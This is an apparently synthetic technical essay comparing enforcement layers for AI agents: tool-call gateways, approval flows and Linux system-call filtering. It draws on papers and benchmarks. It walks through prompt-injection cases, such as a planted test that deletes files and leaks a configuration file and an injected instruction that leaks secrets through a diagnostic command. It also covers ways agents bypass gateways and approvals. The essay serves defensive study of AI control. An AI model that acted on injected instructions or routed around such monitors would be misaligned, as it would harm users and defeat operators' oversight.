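# Where to enforce rules on an AI agent's actions: tool calls, system calls, network egress or credentials

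## What an enforcement layer is and how to compare layers

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software that can act on its output. The model reads a task and produces either an answer or a request for an action. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, until the task ends or someone stops it. Each request goes to a tool, which is a function that runs a shell command, edits a file, queries a database or sends a message.

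An agent can do harm because its model misunderstands the task, because it pursues something else, or because an outsider has planted text in a web page or file to steer it (prompt injection). In each case the harm is an effect, meaning a change outside the agent's own process, such as a deleted file, a sent message or a changed database row. Operators therefore write rules about effects. An enforcement layer is a point between the model's output and the effect where software can check those rules and allow or refuse the action. The tool call, the operating system, the network exit and the service that hands out credentials are all enforcement layers. The choice of layer matters because the same action takes a different form at each one, and some actions never reach some layers.

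### One action, from model output to effect

For example, when a coding agent has fixed a bug and needs to open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into a shared code base, the model writes a tool call. This is a structured request with a tool name, such as "create pull request", and arguments for the repository, branch and title. The tool call is only text until the agent's software parses it and starts the tool code, an ordinary program that builds a web request, attaches an access token and encrypts the result. The tool code cannot control the network card directly, so it makes system calls, which are requests to the operating system kernel, to open a connection and send the data. The traffic then leaves the machine, perhaps through an egress proxy, a server that all outbound traffic must pass through. The code host decrypts the request, looks up whose token it is, and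 checks that the owner may open pull requests in that repository. It then writes a row to its database, which is the effect of the tool call.

Before opening the pull request, the agent ran the test suite. Suppose someone has planted a test in the repository that, besides making ordinary assertions, deletes a file outside the repository and posts a configuration file to an outside host. The model requested neither action, and its tool call, "run the tests", is identical to the one it would have made for a harmless test suite.

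| Where | Opening the pull request | Deleting the outside file | Posting the configuration file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Repository, branch, title | "Run the tests" | "Run the tests" |
| System call | Connection to an address, encrypted bytes | Removal of a file at a given path | Read of a file at a given path, connection to an address, encrypted bytes |
| Network exit | Connection to the code host | Nothing | Connection to an unfamiliar host |
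| Credential use | Code-host token, for this operation | Nothing | Nothing |

The credential row is blank for both planted effects because neither needs a secret. The test process already has permission to delete local files, and the outside host accepts anything sent to it. The tool-call row contains everything worth knowing about the pull request. It also has an entry for both planted effects, but that entry is no more useful than a blank because it contains nothing about the damage.

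### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The idea of a single checkpoint for every access goes back at least to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which reported a panel's work for the US Air Force on shared computers. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use one computer at the same time, and some of them would write and run their own programs. The panel was concerned about a malicious user with legitimate access, which is also a fair description of an agent under prompt injection.

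It proposed the reference monitor, an idea that Anderson traced to work by Lampson and by Graham and Denning. The monitor checks every reference that a program makes to another program, to data or to a device against a list of authorised references. One can picture the list as a matrix with a row for each subject (a user or a running program), a column for each object (a file, a device, another program) and the permitted operations in the cells. The hardware and software that carry out the check must be tamper-proof, run on every reference and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

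Because a reference monitor must check every reference, Anderson argued that any programs exempt from the check become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small. His example was a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635, running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own memory, much as a reference monitor would. But programs called the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the register check suspended. The supervisor could not serve as the monitor either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

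*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, the University of California San Diego and four other organisations, discusses an incident at OpenAI that involved the same fault. The sandbox restricted the agents' direct connections, but its restrictions did not cover a shared package service that had wider rights than the agents and could make outbound requests on their behalf.

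*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, which courses still teach (e.g. Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017). One of them, complete mediation, is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". The paper's short explanation of this principle covers most of what goes wrong in practice. The check must hold during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. The system must have a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. If it stores the result of an earlier check to save time, it must update that result when someone's authority changes.

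Identifying the source is difficult with agents because the planted test and the agent's own editing tool may well run under the same user account. A check based on the account cannot tell them apart.

Gaps in mediation survive because normal use does not exercise improper access paths, so nobody notices a path that skips the check. The mechanism should therefore be small enough to inspect line by line. Defaults also affect whether gaps are noticed. An omission from a list of what the agent may do causes a refusal, and a user complains, but an omission from a list of what it may not do goes unnoticed. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that such measures have limits, because preventing every unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and proving that it has been met requires having anticipated every threat.

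The check can be split across several places. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an untrusted component and draws an "action boundary" around it, made up of all the interfaces through which the agent reaches protected resources (files, commands, the network and stored state). The monitor on that boundary may consist of several enforcement points, such as an egress proxy and a tool gateway (a separate service that decides on tool calls before they run). Together they must check every security-relevant action before it happens, and the agent must have no way around them. Complete mediation is then a property of the whole arrangement, so a single layer can be useful even if it falls well short of complete mediation by itself.

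### Three criteria

A layer's coverage is the set of effects that must pass through it. If a coding agent has both a dedicated editing tool and a shell, the editing tool does not cover file changes, because a shell command can make the same change. This is true even if the agent makes nearly all of its edits through the tool and a log of the tool's calls looks complete for months.

Semantic legibility is how fully the events visible at a layer show what an action does, to whom or what, and for which task.

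The third criterion is how much work it takes to keep the agent from tampering with the monitor. Some monitors need a separate process, while others need a separate machine or changes to the kernel. Each has its own trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the enforcement to hold.

Coverage corresponds to Anderson's requirement that the check run on every reference, and cost to his requirements that the mechanism be tamper-proof and small. Legibility has no counterpart on his list, and he hardly needed one. The Air Force's rules concerned which user could read which file, and the machine's events were attempts by a user's program to read a file, so the rules and events used the same terms. But when an operator tells an agent to "change only what the bug fix requires", the rule uses terms that do not appear in any system call.

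### The semantic gap

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this mismatch the semantic gap at the security boundary. The paper argues that even if a perfectly aligned model wrote a correct policy granting only the access the task needs, it would still be hard to choose the layer that should enforce it, because the policy and the enforceable events are at different levels of abstraction. Ordinary computers reduce the problem by stacking layers, each of which makes the decisions it has the information for. The kernel controls which directories a browser may write to, while the browser controls which cookies go to which website, a finer decision that the kernel could not make because it does not represent cookies. The paper says that agents have no such stack and turn a very general instruction directly into a low-level action.

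That is too strong if taken literally, since an agent's actions still pass through a process, a kernel and a network. The narrower claim later in the paper, that agents have no layer with a fixed vocabulary of actions for stating the rule, is more convincing. Mobile apps and programs that call a kernel do have such a layer. An agent combines tools as it goes and visits arbitrary addresses, and its rules use words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" whose meaning changes with the context.

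The paper supports its position with eleven known attacks on commercial agents, which its authors selected and analysed after the fact. These show that the gap occurs but are weak evidence of how often it is the cause of a failure. One case fits the argument closely. The coding agent Claude Code asked for human approval before many shell commands that could send data out, but ran one network diagnostic command without asking. The command looked harmless at the tool call, but its ordinary operation included a lookup that could carry data to an outside server, and an injected instruction used it to leak secrets.

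*Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) also identifies this gap, starting from the history of operating systems. It traces a progression from system calls, through proxies that run beside cloud services and intercept their traffic, to the mediation of tool calls. System calls have a binary interface and specified side effects, so an operator can analyse in advance what a filter on them will do. Tools are described in natural language, and nobody has to declare their side effects. In the paper's example, an agent reads "clean up old records" as permission for a bulk deletion and calls a deletion tool with a wildcard. The tool call shows the wildcard but not whether the user intended it.

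Legibility does not simply rise from the kernel up towards the model. A system call that removes a file shows exactly what will happen but not why. A tool call gives a better indication of the purpose, but how well it shows what will happen depends on the tool. "Run the tests" is the extreme case, since files in the repository determine everything it does.

### A small formalisation

Coverage and legibility fit into a few symbols. The formalisation is this text's own.

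Let E be the set of effects that an agent could cause in its environment. A policy divides E into allowed effects A and forbidden effects F. A layer has a set M ⊆ E of effects that each produce an event of their own at the layer before they happen, and an observation function o that maps an effect in M to that event as it appears there. The monitor is a function d from events to "allow" or "refuse". It enforces the policy exactly if it stops every effect in F and no effect in A. Such a d exists if and only if

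1. F ⊆ M, and
2. no allowed effect a in M and forbidden effect f satisfy o(a) = o(f).

A forbidden effect outside M happens without any decision by d. If o(a) = o(f), d returns the same verdict for both, so it either refuses the allowed effect a or permits the forbidden effect f. Conversely, if both conditions hold, a d that refuses exactly the events in o(F), the set of events that forbidden effects produce, blocks every forbidden effect and no allowed one. For a monitor with memory, "effect" means the effect together with everything the layer has recorded before it.

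Suppose the test run legitimately downloads a package p from a public registry, and the planted test sends out the leak l. Both travel as encrypted web traffic. A kernel filter that checks only protocol and port has o₁(p) = o₁(l) = (TCP, 443), where 443 is the standard port for encrypted web connections. The filter covers both effects, so F ⊆ M holds for this leak, but the second condition fails. Blocking port 443 to keep the configuration file from leaking would also block the package download, and no rule based on ports can avoid this.

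Suppose a finer observation, o₂, also returns the host name, as an egress proxy can. Then o₂(p) includes the registry's name and o₂(l) includes the outside host's, so a list of permitted hosts separates them. But if a different leak, l′, uploads the same file to an account on the registry itself, then o₂(p) = o₂(l′). Telling a download from an upload requires o₃, which includes the content of the request, and that means reading traffic that encryption is meant to hide. Even o₃ can miss a leak, because a request for a download can itself carry data.

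The two conditions fail in different ways, and an operator should know which one is failing. When o confuses allowed and forbidden effects, a strict rule still buys safety at the price of useful work. When a forbidden effect lies outside M, no rule about that effect at that layer has any force, however strict. The deletion by the planted test is in this position at the tool call. (One could instead count it as inside M, with "run the tests" as its event. Then it shares that event with every honest test, the second condition fails, and the choice is again between running the tests and not running them.)

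The symbols don't cover the third criterion because M, o and d are fixed in this notation, but an agent that can edit the monitor's rules or stop its process can change them.

### What a soundness theorem has to assume

Under certain conditions, a formal proof can make enforcement independent of the model's behaviour. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) describes an agent that tests a client's web servers for vulnerabilities. The client permits up to 10,000 requests in total, only to subdomains of one domain and only with the read-only HTTP methods GET and HEAD. The agent may send reports only to the operator's dashboard, and it may not access local files or start processes.

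A contract C turns this brief into conditions on events. Each event records a class of effect (network, file or process execution), its parameters, a time and the agent's identity. An event is admissible, given the events before it, if it meets five conditions: its target is in scope, its effect is on the allowed list, its effect is not on the forbidden list, the budget still has room, and any declared flow of data goes to an authorised destination. The monitor lets admissible events through and drops the rest. Run_C(P) is the sequence of events that remain from a proposed sequence P. By the soundness theorem, Run_C(P) satisfies C for every finite P.

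The proof is by induction on the length of P. The empty trace satisfies any contract. At each step, the monitor either drops the event, which leaves a compliant trace unchanged, or appends it after finding it admissible. This follows almost directly from the definition of the monitor, and because P is arbitrary, the result holds whether the model is confused, prompt-injected or hostile. The proof assistant Lean checked the formal core.

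The difficulty lies between P and an actual computer. David and colleagues put it into what they call the Effect Observability Assumption: every effect that really occurs corresponds to an event, and the monitor handles that event before the effect. To apply the theorem, an operator must establish three things that Lean does not verify:

- every effect of the modelled kinds produces a correct event;
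- every such event reaches the monitor before execution, and the effect cannot go ahead after a refusal;
- the software that extracts events labels every disclosure that the operator has chosen to model.

In the notation above, requiring events to reach the monitor in time means that the effects must be in M, while requiring correct events and labels concerns o. If a tool bypasses the monitor, the assumption is false and the theorem guarantees nothing about the system. The paper reports no measurements of a deployed monitor, so it doesn't show how often real systems meet these requirements.

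The assumption also limits where the monitor can sit. A hook in the kernel can enforce rules on destinations, files and processes, but it does not expose the method of an encrypted web request. A contract that permits GET and forbids POST, the usual method for submitting data, therefore needs a monitor in the tool wrapper, the browser, a web proxy or another point where the request is readable. The paper also proves a result that resembles the second condition above but applies to whole sequences of events. A monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule treats alike any two sequences that the monitor cannot distinguish. The proof relies on two assumptions about the monitor, which anyone using the result must justify for their own monitor. The paper's event model omits the content of what the agent sends, so two requests of equal size to one host count as the same event even if one of them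 contains a password.

The same paper explains why inspecting code before it runs, including any planted tests, cannot fully replace runtime monitoring. No procedure can decide in every case whether a tool written in a general-purpose programming language will ever attempt a forbidden effect, since such a procedure would also solve the halting problem. An analysis can err on the side of caution and reject some harmless code, and it would have many chances to do so with a test suite that changes with every commit.

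In the planted test, a monitor at the tool call gets no file event for the deletion, so the assumption is false and the theorem gives no guarantee. If the monitor receives file events from the kernel and the contract confines changes to the repository, it blocks the deletion. To stop the configuration file from being sent out, the monitor needs network events that name at least the destination. The name would not be enough if the destination were the code host, which the agent has to reach to open its pull request.

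## Checking tool calls in the agent framework or a gateway

The tool call is the first point where ordinary software can block a model's action. Because the call is still structured text, an operator can write rules about recipients, repositories and sums of money instead of addresses and bytes.

### How a check runs

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a checker that uses a library to modify the client software through which the agent talks to its model. When a response from the model contains a tool call, the library suspends the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate service. The service extracts all text from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and flags the call as suspicious if anything is nested more deeply. It compares the text with 22 patterns, including ones for database attacks, paths to sensitive files and personal data. It then applies the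 operator's own policies and answers "allow", "block" or "pending".

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback. Text planted in the feedback makes the model call the database tool with a query that reads the user table and then deletes the audit log. A legitimate query would go to the same tool, so the deletion is visible only in the argument. If the verdict is "pending", a person reads the tool's name, its arguments and the warnings, then clicks to allow or block the call. The agent stays suspended while the library polls for the decision every two seconds for up to five minutes.

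In tests by Yuan and colleagues, the checker blocked all 48 attacks in a set they had assembled from known techniques. This is weak evidence that it would block unfamiliar attacks, since the same people chose the checker's patterns and the test set. The checker also wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries with an "or" in their conditions, which resembles a common database attack. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes at least a second to respond.

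### Inside the agent's process or outside it

A check can run as a hook, a function that the agent framework calls at a fixed point, such as just before a tool starts. It can also run in a gateway between the agent and its tools.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, made gateways easier to build. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) explains that an MCP server publishes a list of tools with a description and an argument format for each. The agent's software calls a tool by sending the server a message with the tool's name and arguments. The server may be a program on the same machine or a remote service. Since every call has the same form, a gateway can act as the agent's MCP server, check each call and pass it on to the real server. The protocol does not require anyone to check a call before running it.

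*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for such checkers, compares the two positions. A hook has access to the user's original request, the whole conversation and the agent's memory. It can cover any kind of tool whose code the developers have routed through it. A gateway receives the calls and their results, but it gets the original request only if the agent's software passes it on. However, the agent's code cannot bypass the gateway if the network offers no other route to the tools.

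Son objects to hooks because they share the agent's memory and privileges, so any code that runs in the agent's process can skip the check, replace it or override its result. How much this matters depends on what the model can run. A model with a shell under the same user account may be able to change the files that configure the hook, but a model that can only look up the weather and send messages can't alter the hook, even if an attacker has completely deceived it.

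Moving the decision to a separate service does not remove this weakness if the agent's process still has to ask for the decision. The checker by Yuan and colleagues works this way, and they say it does not cover calls made outside the modified client. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway on a separate host that the agent has no credentials for. By default, the gateway only returns a verdict and the agent's software still runs the tool, but in an optional mode the gateway forwards permitted calls to the tools itself. Kodathala did not compare the gateway with an in-process defence on a common benchmark, so the case for a separate host still rests on design reasoning rather than measurement.

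### Rules about callers and history

Pattern matching on arguments uses only part of what is available at a tool call. In AARM, an action is a tuple

a = (t, op, p, id, ctx, ts)

where t is the tool, op the operation, p the parameters and ts the time. The field id holds the identities behind the call: the human user, the service account, the session and the permissions of each. The field ctx is the context of the session, which begins with the user's request and grows with every action:

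ctxₙ = ctxₙ₋₁ ∪ {aₙ, rₙ, δₙ}

Here rₙ is the result of action aₙ, and δₙ stands for signals the monitor derives from it. These include the sensitivity of the data the agent has read and an estimate of how far the action has drifted from the user's request.

Errico gives an example in which Alice asks an agent to summarise third-quarter sales for her company's leadership. The agent queries the customer table, and the monitor notes that the session now contains personal data. The agent then calls the email tool with an outside address and the subject "Customer Data". A rule denies the call if

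1. the tool is email,
2. the recipient is outside the company's domains, and
3. the data classification of the session includes personal data.

Alice may query customers and she may write to partners, so neither action breaks a rule by itself. The monitor can enforce a rule on the combination because it keeps the history and the recipient's address in one record. A kernel filter could detect little more than the agent opening an encrypted connection to a mail server.

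The third condition depends on what the agent has read during the session, not on the email's contents. Once the agent has read customer data, the monitor will therefore refuse even a harmless note to a partner about a meeting time. Searching the email for personal data would be more precise but easier to evade, because the model can summarise or paraphrase what it has read. The rule also fails if the monitor does not label the query result as personal data, or if the agent reads the same records by a route that the monitor does not cover. In either case, the third condition is false and the email is sent.

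In AARM, the monitor can allow a call, deny it, change its parameters, ask a person, or defer the call until more information arrives. Context can also make the monitor more lenient. For example, it can lift a default ban on deleting database records when the user owns the records and has asked the agent to clean up yesterday's test data. This partly solves the problem in Steinder and Franke's wildcard deletion example, where the call did not show what the user intended. But the exception relies on the monitor having an accurate copy of the user's request, and at a gateway that copy comes from the agent's own software, which Errico classes as untrusted.

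### What the call leaves out

A shell tool accepts a whole program as one string. Before the program runs, the check has to determine from the string which files the program will change and which hosts it will contact. If the string starts a script, most of that information is in the script file.

Son measured how well a gateway can judge tool calls from their text. The gateway first applies fixed rules: argument formats, trust levels for agents, rate limits and patterns for known attacks. It then asks a language model whether the call is dangerous, and finally applies a list of 12 principles. On 101 tool calls that Son had labelled, the full gateway stopped 30 of the 37 dangerous ones and wrongly stopped 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without the language model, it stopped only 10 of the 37 dangerous calls. The language model took about a third of a second per call, while all the other steps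 together took about 11 microseconds.

One of the dangerous calls that got through was a shell command that hid all the files in a web server's directory by renaming them. The language model rated it harmless. The command was short and easy to read, but renaming files is harmless in most directories, and the damage depended on what these files were for.

Dedicated tools have clearer arguments, but the code behind them can do more than they declare. Errico treats tool code as only partially trusted because the monitor controls which arguments a tool receives, but not what the tool does with them. Kodathala cites postmark-mcp, an MCP package for sending email, which had 15 clean releases before its publisher added code to leak emails. A call to send a message would have looked the same before and after the change. Even without malicious code, a file path that pointed to a permitted file during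 the check may point to a different one when the tool opens it. Son leaves such races between concurrent operations out of scope.

### Signed requests and the aiAuthZ tests

Kodathala's gateway addresses one of these weaknesses, the untrusted account of who asked for what. Each user signs every message with a secret key. The signature covers the user's name, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a single-use number. The gateway rejects repeated messages and, by default, any whose timestamp is more than five minutes off. Every tool call must carry the identifier of the latest verified message. Text on a web page such as "the owner has approved this" does not affect the role that the gateway assigns to the caller.

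When a call arrives, the gateway checks whether the agent's role may use the tool, and refuses calls to tools that the policy does not mention. It then compares the arguments with lists of permitted or forbidden file paths, web addresses and recipients, and limits how much data a call may write. It applies rate limits last so that refused calls do not count towards them, which prevents an attacker from using up the allowance with bad requests.

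Kodathala tested how much protection models provide by themselves, using eight attack scenarios adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week exercise in which 20 researchers probed live agents. Kodathala ran each scenario five times on each of 15 models, at different sampling temperatures, and a model failed a scenario if it made a dangerous call in any run. Fable 5 refused all eight attacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each refused three, and Opus 4.8, the most expensive model, refused four. Qwen3 Max refused one of four before the provider's rate limit ended its test. A content-safety classifier missed half of the attack prompts because they read like ordinary requests.

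With the gateway in place, no dangerous call got through from any model, and each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds. The gateway was certain to block these calls, because the caller had a non-owner role and every scenario needed a tool that the policy reserved for owners. Kodathala acknowledges this but considers the result valuable because an operator gets the same outcome whichever model is behind the gateway.

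In nine case studies from the same exercise, the full gateway blocked the forbidden call every time, while a version that checked arguments but didn't use signatures to authenticate the user blocked it in four. In the other five, an impostor used a tool that the owner legitimately needs. The simpler version couldn't tell the impostor's call from the owner's, so it had to permit both or refuse both. Verifying the user's identity lets the gateway distinguish the forbidden call from the allowed one, which is the second condition for exact enforcement.

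Signatures do not help when an agent follows injected instructions within the user's own session, as in the banking tests of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. In these tests, the agent does tasks such as paying a bill while reading text that contains an attacker's instructions. Kodathala ran 20 task-attack pairs per condition on each of two models, with a gateway policy that allowed payments only to known payees.

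| | Fable 5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, no defence | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks that succeeded, gateway | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks completed without an attack, no defence | 100% | 100% |
| Tasks completed without an attack, gateway | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks completed under attack, no defence | 0% | 60% |
| Tasks completed under attack, gateway | 0% | 40% |

The gateway blocked all seven calls that the models made on the attacker's behalf, including payments and two password changes. It also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, which caused the whole fall from 100% to 80% because the test had so few tasks. No attack succeeded without the gateway either, so in this test it blocked useful work without lowering the attack success rate. Spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart, did worse, with 2 of 20 attacks succeeding on Gemini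 3 Flash.

The refused payment is hard to avoid with a rule of this kind, because a first payment the user wants can have the same form as one an attacker wants, and both can come from the same verified user. To tell them apart, the gateway would need to determine what the user meant.

### Tools that never reach the gateway

Kodathala also tested two agent runtimes with their built-in shell, file and web tools left on alongside the gateway. The model carried out the sensitive action with the built-in tools, and the gateway never received a call. This required no attack, because the built-in tools could do the same job without a check. The paper does not give the number of runs, so the test shows that the bypass happens but not how often.

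The paper proposes three remedies, from weakest to strongest:

- a program that scans the configuration files of common runtimes and reports a failure if built-in tools overlap with the gateway's;
- a deployment in which the agent has no access to the host's files and can reach the network only through the gateway;
- a credential broker in the gateway, which keeps all secrets and uses them only for calls that the gateway has approved.

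The scan works only if the operator repeats it whenever the configuration changes, and only for runtimes it recognises. The other two remedies move part of the enforcement to the network exit and the credentials. Even the strongest remedy does not prevent actions that need no secret, such as deleting a local file.

### Approvals that do not hold

A check can also receive the right call, return the right decision and still fail to stop the effect. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested what happens in six open-source frameworks when a person pauses, rejects or cancels an agent's work. The tests used small fixed programs instead of a language model. Each tool wrote a line to a log when it acted, so the order of events was unambiguous.

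Five of the frameworks can ask a person for approval before a tool runs. In all five, the request paused only its own branch of the work, so an action on a parallel branch took effect while the person was still deciding. The sixth framework, CrewAI, asks for human feedback only after a tool has run.

| Framework | Parallel action ran during the approval pause | Earlier action ran again after approval | Action took effect after cancellation | At a deadline |
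|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Action took effect late |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No late effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Action took effect late |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | Stopped asynchronous tools, refused to set a timeout on others |
| CrewAI | No prior approval | No result | Yes | Caller had to wait, and the action took effect |
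| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Action took effect late |

In the Python frameworks, the cancellation failures involved tools that ran on a separate worker thread and continued after the framework had reported the cancellation. Both versions of LangGraph repeated actions because LangGraph reruns a paused step from the beginning, including anything the step did before it requested approval. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan imposed a deadline from outside.

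Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to locate the approval failure more exactly. All 577 actions that ran in parallel with the approval request in the same step took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval request on its own branch.

In a second experiment, four live models each did three tasks 100 times in LangGraph. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, the consequential action took effect during the pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and a DeepSeek model for none. Whenever a model requested the consequential action in the same turn as a harmless lookup, the action took effect before anyone could reject it. The counts differ only because some models did this more often than others.

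That last result depends on the test having put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another. In the random workflows, actions placed after the approval on the same branch always waited, so putting an approval directly before a payment does hold the payment. Actions on parallel branches can still run during the pause, which is dangerous if the developer assumed that a pause stops the whole workflow.

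Khan also wrote the tasks so that the dangerous combination could arise, and it was rare in tasks not written that way. On the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, two models produced 71 batches with an action that would need approval, and none also contained a harmless lookup, but GPT-4o put two consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 batches. When a task called for two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Whether actions are batched together seems to depend more on the task than on any caution by the model. None of the 13 reports of related failures found on public issue trackers described an action going ahead while someone was deciding whether to approve it.

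The repair is a separate program, SoundGate, which every tool must ask before it acts. The tool sends the identifier of the run, a key that stays the same if the framework repeats the action, and a note of whether the action needs approval. The gate then works through a fixed order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this action, it refuses the duplicate.
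3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds it until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise it releases the action.

A tool on a leftover thread can keep computing after a cancellation, but the gate rejects its request to act. Harmless lookups continue during a pause because they don't need the gate's approval. With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs produced an effect during the pause, and on τ-bench the gate added about a millisecond per write.

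The gate works even if the model doesn't cooperate or the scheduler has bugs, but every tool must submit its actions for approval. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to the gate, its actions go ahead silently. Khan therefore adds kernel restrictions that make an unconnected tool fail. The gate's core is small but still had bugs. An early version could release a held action twice, first when a tool resubmitted it as needing no approval and again when the decision came. Random testing found that bug, and model checking found another.

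A framework could build the same component into its own scheduler, or make all branches with effects wait for the approval. Khan accepts both as sound designs. The argument for an external gate is that an operator can install one without waiting for six projects to change their code.

### Counting the paths

Son tried to determine how many paths actually go through a gateway. Son's gateway checks tool calls, although it is part of the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system. Agents run in a WebAssembly sandbox, where they cannot access the gateway's memory and can reach the rest of the system only through a fixed list of functions.

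| Kind of path | Total | Through the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Functions available in the sandbox | 18 | 15 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 |
| All | 59 | 43 |

Ten of the remaining 16 paths only read descriptive information or touch no protected resource. The other six are system calls that can store or retrieve data or exchange messages, and they have no check yet. An earlier version of the paper claimed complete mediation for 123 paths. Son withdrew that claim after rebuilding the test that counts the paths, and now claims complete mediation only for the sandbox functions and the MCP tools.

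The share of 43 in 59 does not measure safety, because the paths are not equally dangerous and an agent needs only one unchecked path. The correction is more informative, because the first count was wrong even though Son had designed the operating system around the gateway and could inspect all of its code. An operator who adds a gateway to an existing framework, with built-in tools and plug-ins from other suppliers, is in a worse position to find every path.

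### The pull request and the planted test

When the coding agent opens its pull request, the check can use the call's arguments, the user's identity and the record of the agent's earlier actions. It can refuse the request if the user did not name that repository, or hold it until someone has read the change.

When the agent runs the tests, the same check receives only "run the tests". The deletion and the posting of the configuration file aren't separate tool calls, so the check has no path or recipient to compare with a list. A person approving the run would also see only "run the tests".

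The session history can help somewhat. If it shows that the agent fetched the code from an outside contributor, a rule could change the call so that the tests start in a container with no network access and no files beyond the repository. The check would then set how tightly to confine the tests, but the operating system would have to enforce the confinement.

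## Checking system calls in the kernel: seccomp, Landlock and eBPF

On its own, a Linux process can do little more than calculate and change its own memory. The kernel controls the disk, the network card and other processes, so a program must make a system call to reach any of them. The planted test needs system calls to delete the outside file and contact the outside host, although neither action was a tool call.

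A check that runs inside the program's own process can miss system calls. Most Unix programs make these calls through wrapper functions in a shared library, and some early monitors replaced that library with one whose wrappers checked each call. In *User Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition*, Jain and Sekar considered this unsuitable for security because a program can skip the wrapper and call the kernel directly. Son objects to hooks in an agent's process for much the same reason.

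Kernel rules also don't depend on how someone words a command. There are many ways to write a shell command that deletes a file, but only a few system calls delete one. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a project called ShellSieve that tested 1,709 lists of forbidden shell commands from GitHub. A language model proposed ways round each list, and the project ran them in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists proved fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

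Some actions don't need a system call. Linux answers some simple requests, such as reading the clock, inside the process, which is harmless. Mapped files matter more. A program needs a system call to map a file into its memory, but afterwards it can change the file with ordinary writes to memory. A monitor therefore has to decide whether to allow changes when the program opens or maps the file, because there may be no later event to check.

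### Seccomp filters

Seccomp lets a process install a filter, a small program that the kernel runs at the start of each system call. According to the Linux kernel documentation, *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the filter receives the call's number, the raw values of its arguments and metadata such as the processor architecture. The filter can let the call run, log it, return an error in its place, pass it to another process or kill the caller. If several filters are installed, the kernel takes the strictest action they return.

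Child processes inherit the filter, and a process can add filters but not remove them. An agent framework can therefore install a filter just before it starts the test suite, and the planted test will run under it.

The arguments tell the filter less than one might expect. To open a file, a program passes flags for reading or writing and the memory address where the file's name is stored. The filter can read the flags, but it cannot follow the address. In the notation of the first section, if f₁ is a write to a file in the repository and f₂ a write to a file outside it, then

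o(f₁) = (open, some address, write)
o(f₂) = (open, some address, write)

A seccomp filter receives the memory address of a file's name but can't read the name itself. It can therefore forbid all deletions, but not only those outside the repository. Forbidding all deletions would break many test suites because they remove their own temporary files. A filter can also stop a process from creating internet sockets (the endpoints of network connections), but it can't choose between hosts because network destinations are stored in memory too.

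Linux restricts filters in this way because another part of the program could change the name in memory after the filter had read it. The purpose of system call filtering is to reduce the amount of kernel code that a program can reach, and according to the Linux kernel documentation it "isn't a sandbox". A test suite never needs to mount a disk, for instance, so a filter that blocks mounting also keeps the suite from reaching any bugs in the mounting code.

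### User notification and the gap between check and use

When a filter passes a call to another process, that process is the supervisor. The Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* describe the exchange:

1. The kernel suspends the calling thread before it runs the call, and notifies the supervisor.
2. The supervisor receives the call's number and arguments. It can also read the caller's memory, and so find the file name that the filter could not.
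3. The supervisor returns an error, carries out the action itself and returns the result, or tells the kernel to continue with the original call.

Telling the kernel to continue is risky because the kernel then reads the file name from the caller's memory again. If another thread has changed the name since the supervisor checked it, the kernel opens a file that the supervisor never approved. This is the check-to-use gap, or time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race.

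After Jann Horn of Google reported the problem, Brauner, Cook and Kerrisk added a warning to the *seccomp_unotify.2* manual page that user notification "can not be used to implement a security policy". User notification is intended for nearly the opposite of confinement, such as letting a container manager mount a disk for a container that lacks the right to do so.

The race the manual describes arises only when the supervisor lets the original call continue. If the supervisor instead copies the file name, checks the copy and opens the file itself, it no longer depends on the caller's memory. Since Linux 5.9, it can also pass the open file back to the caller. This is hard to get right because a signal can interrupt the suspended call, and the caller may then reuse the memory. After every read, the supervisor therefore has to confirm that the call is still pending. It also has to interpret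 the name exactly as the kernel would have for that caller.

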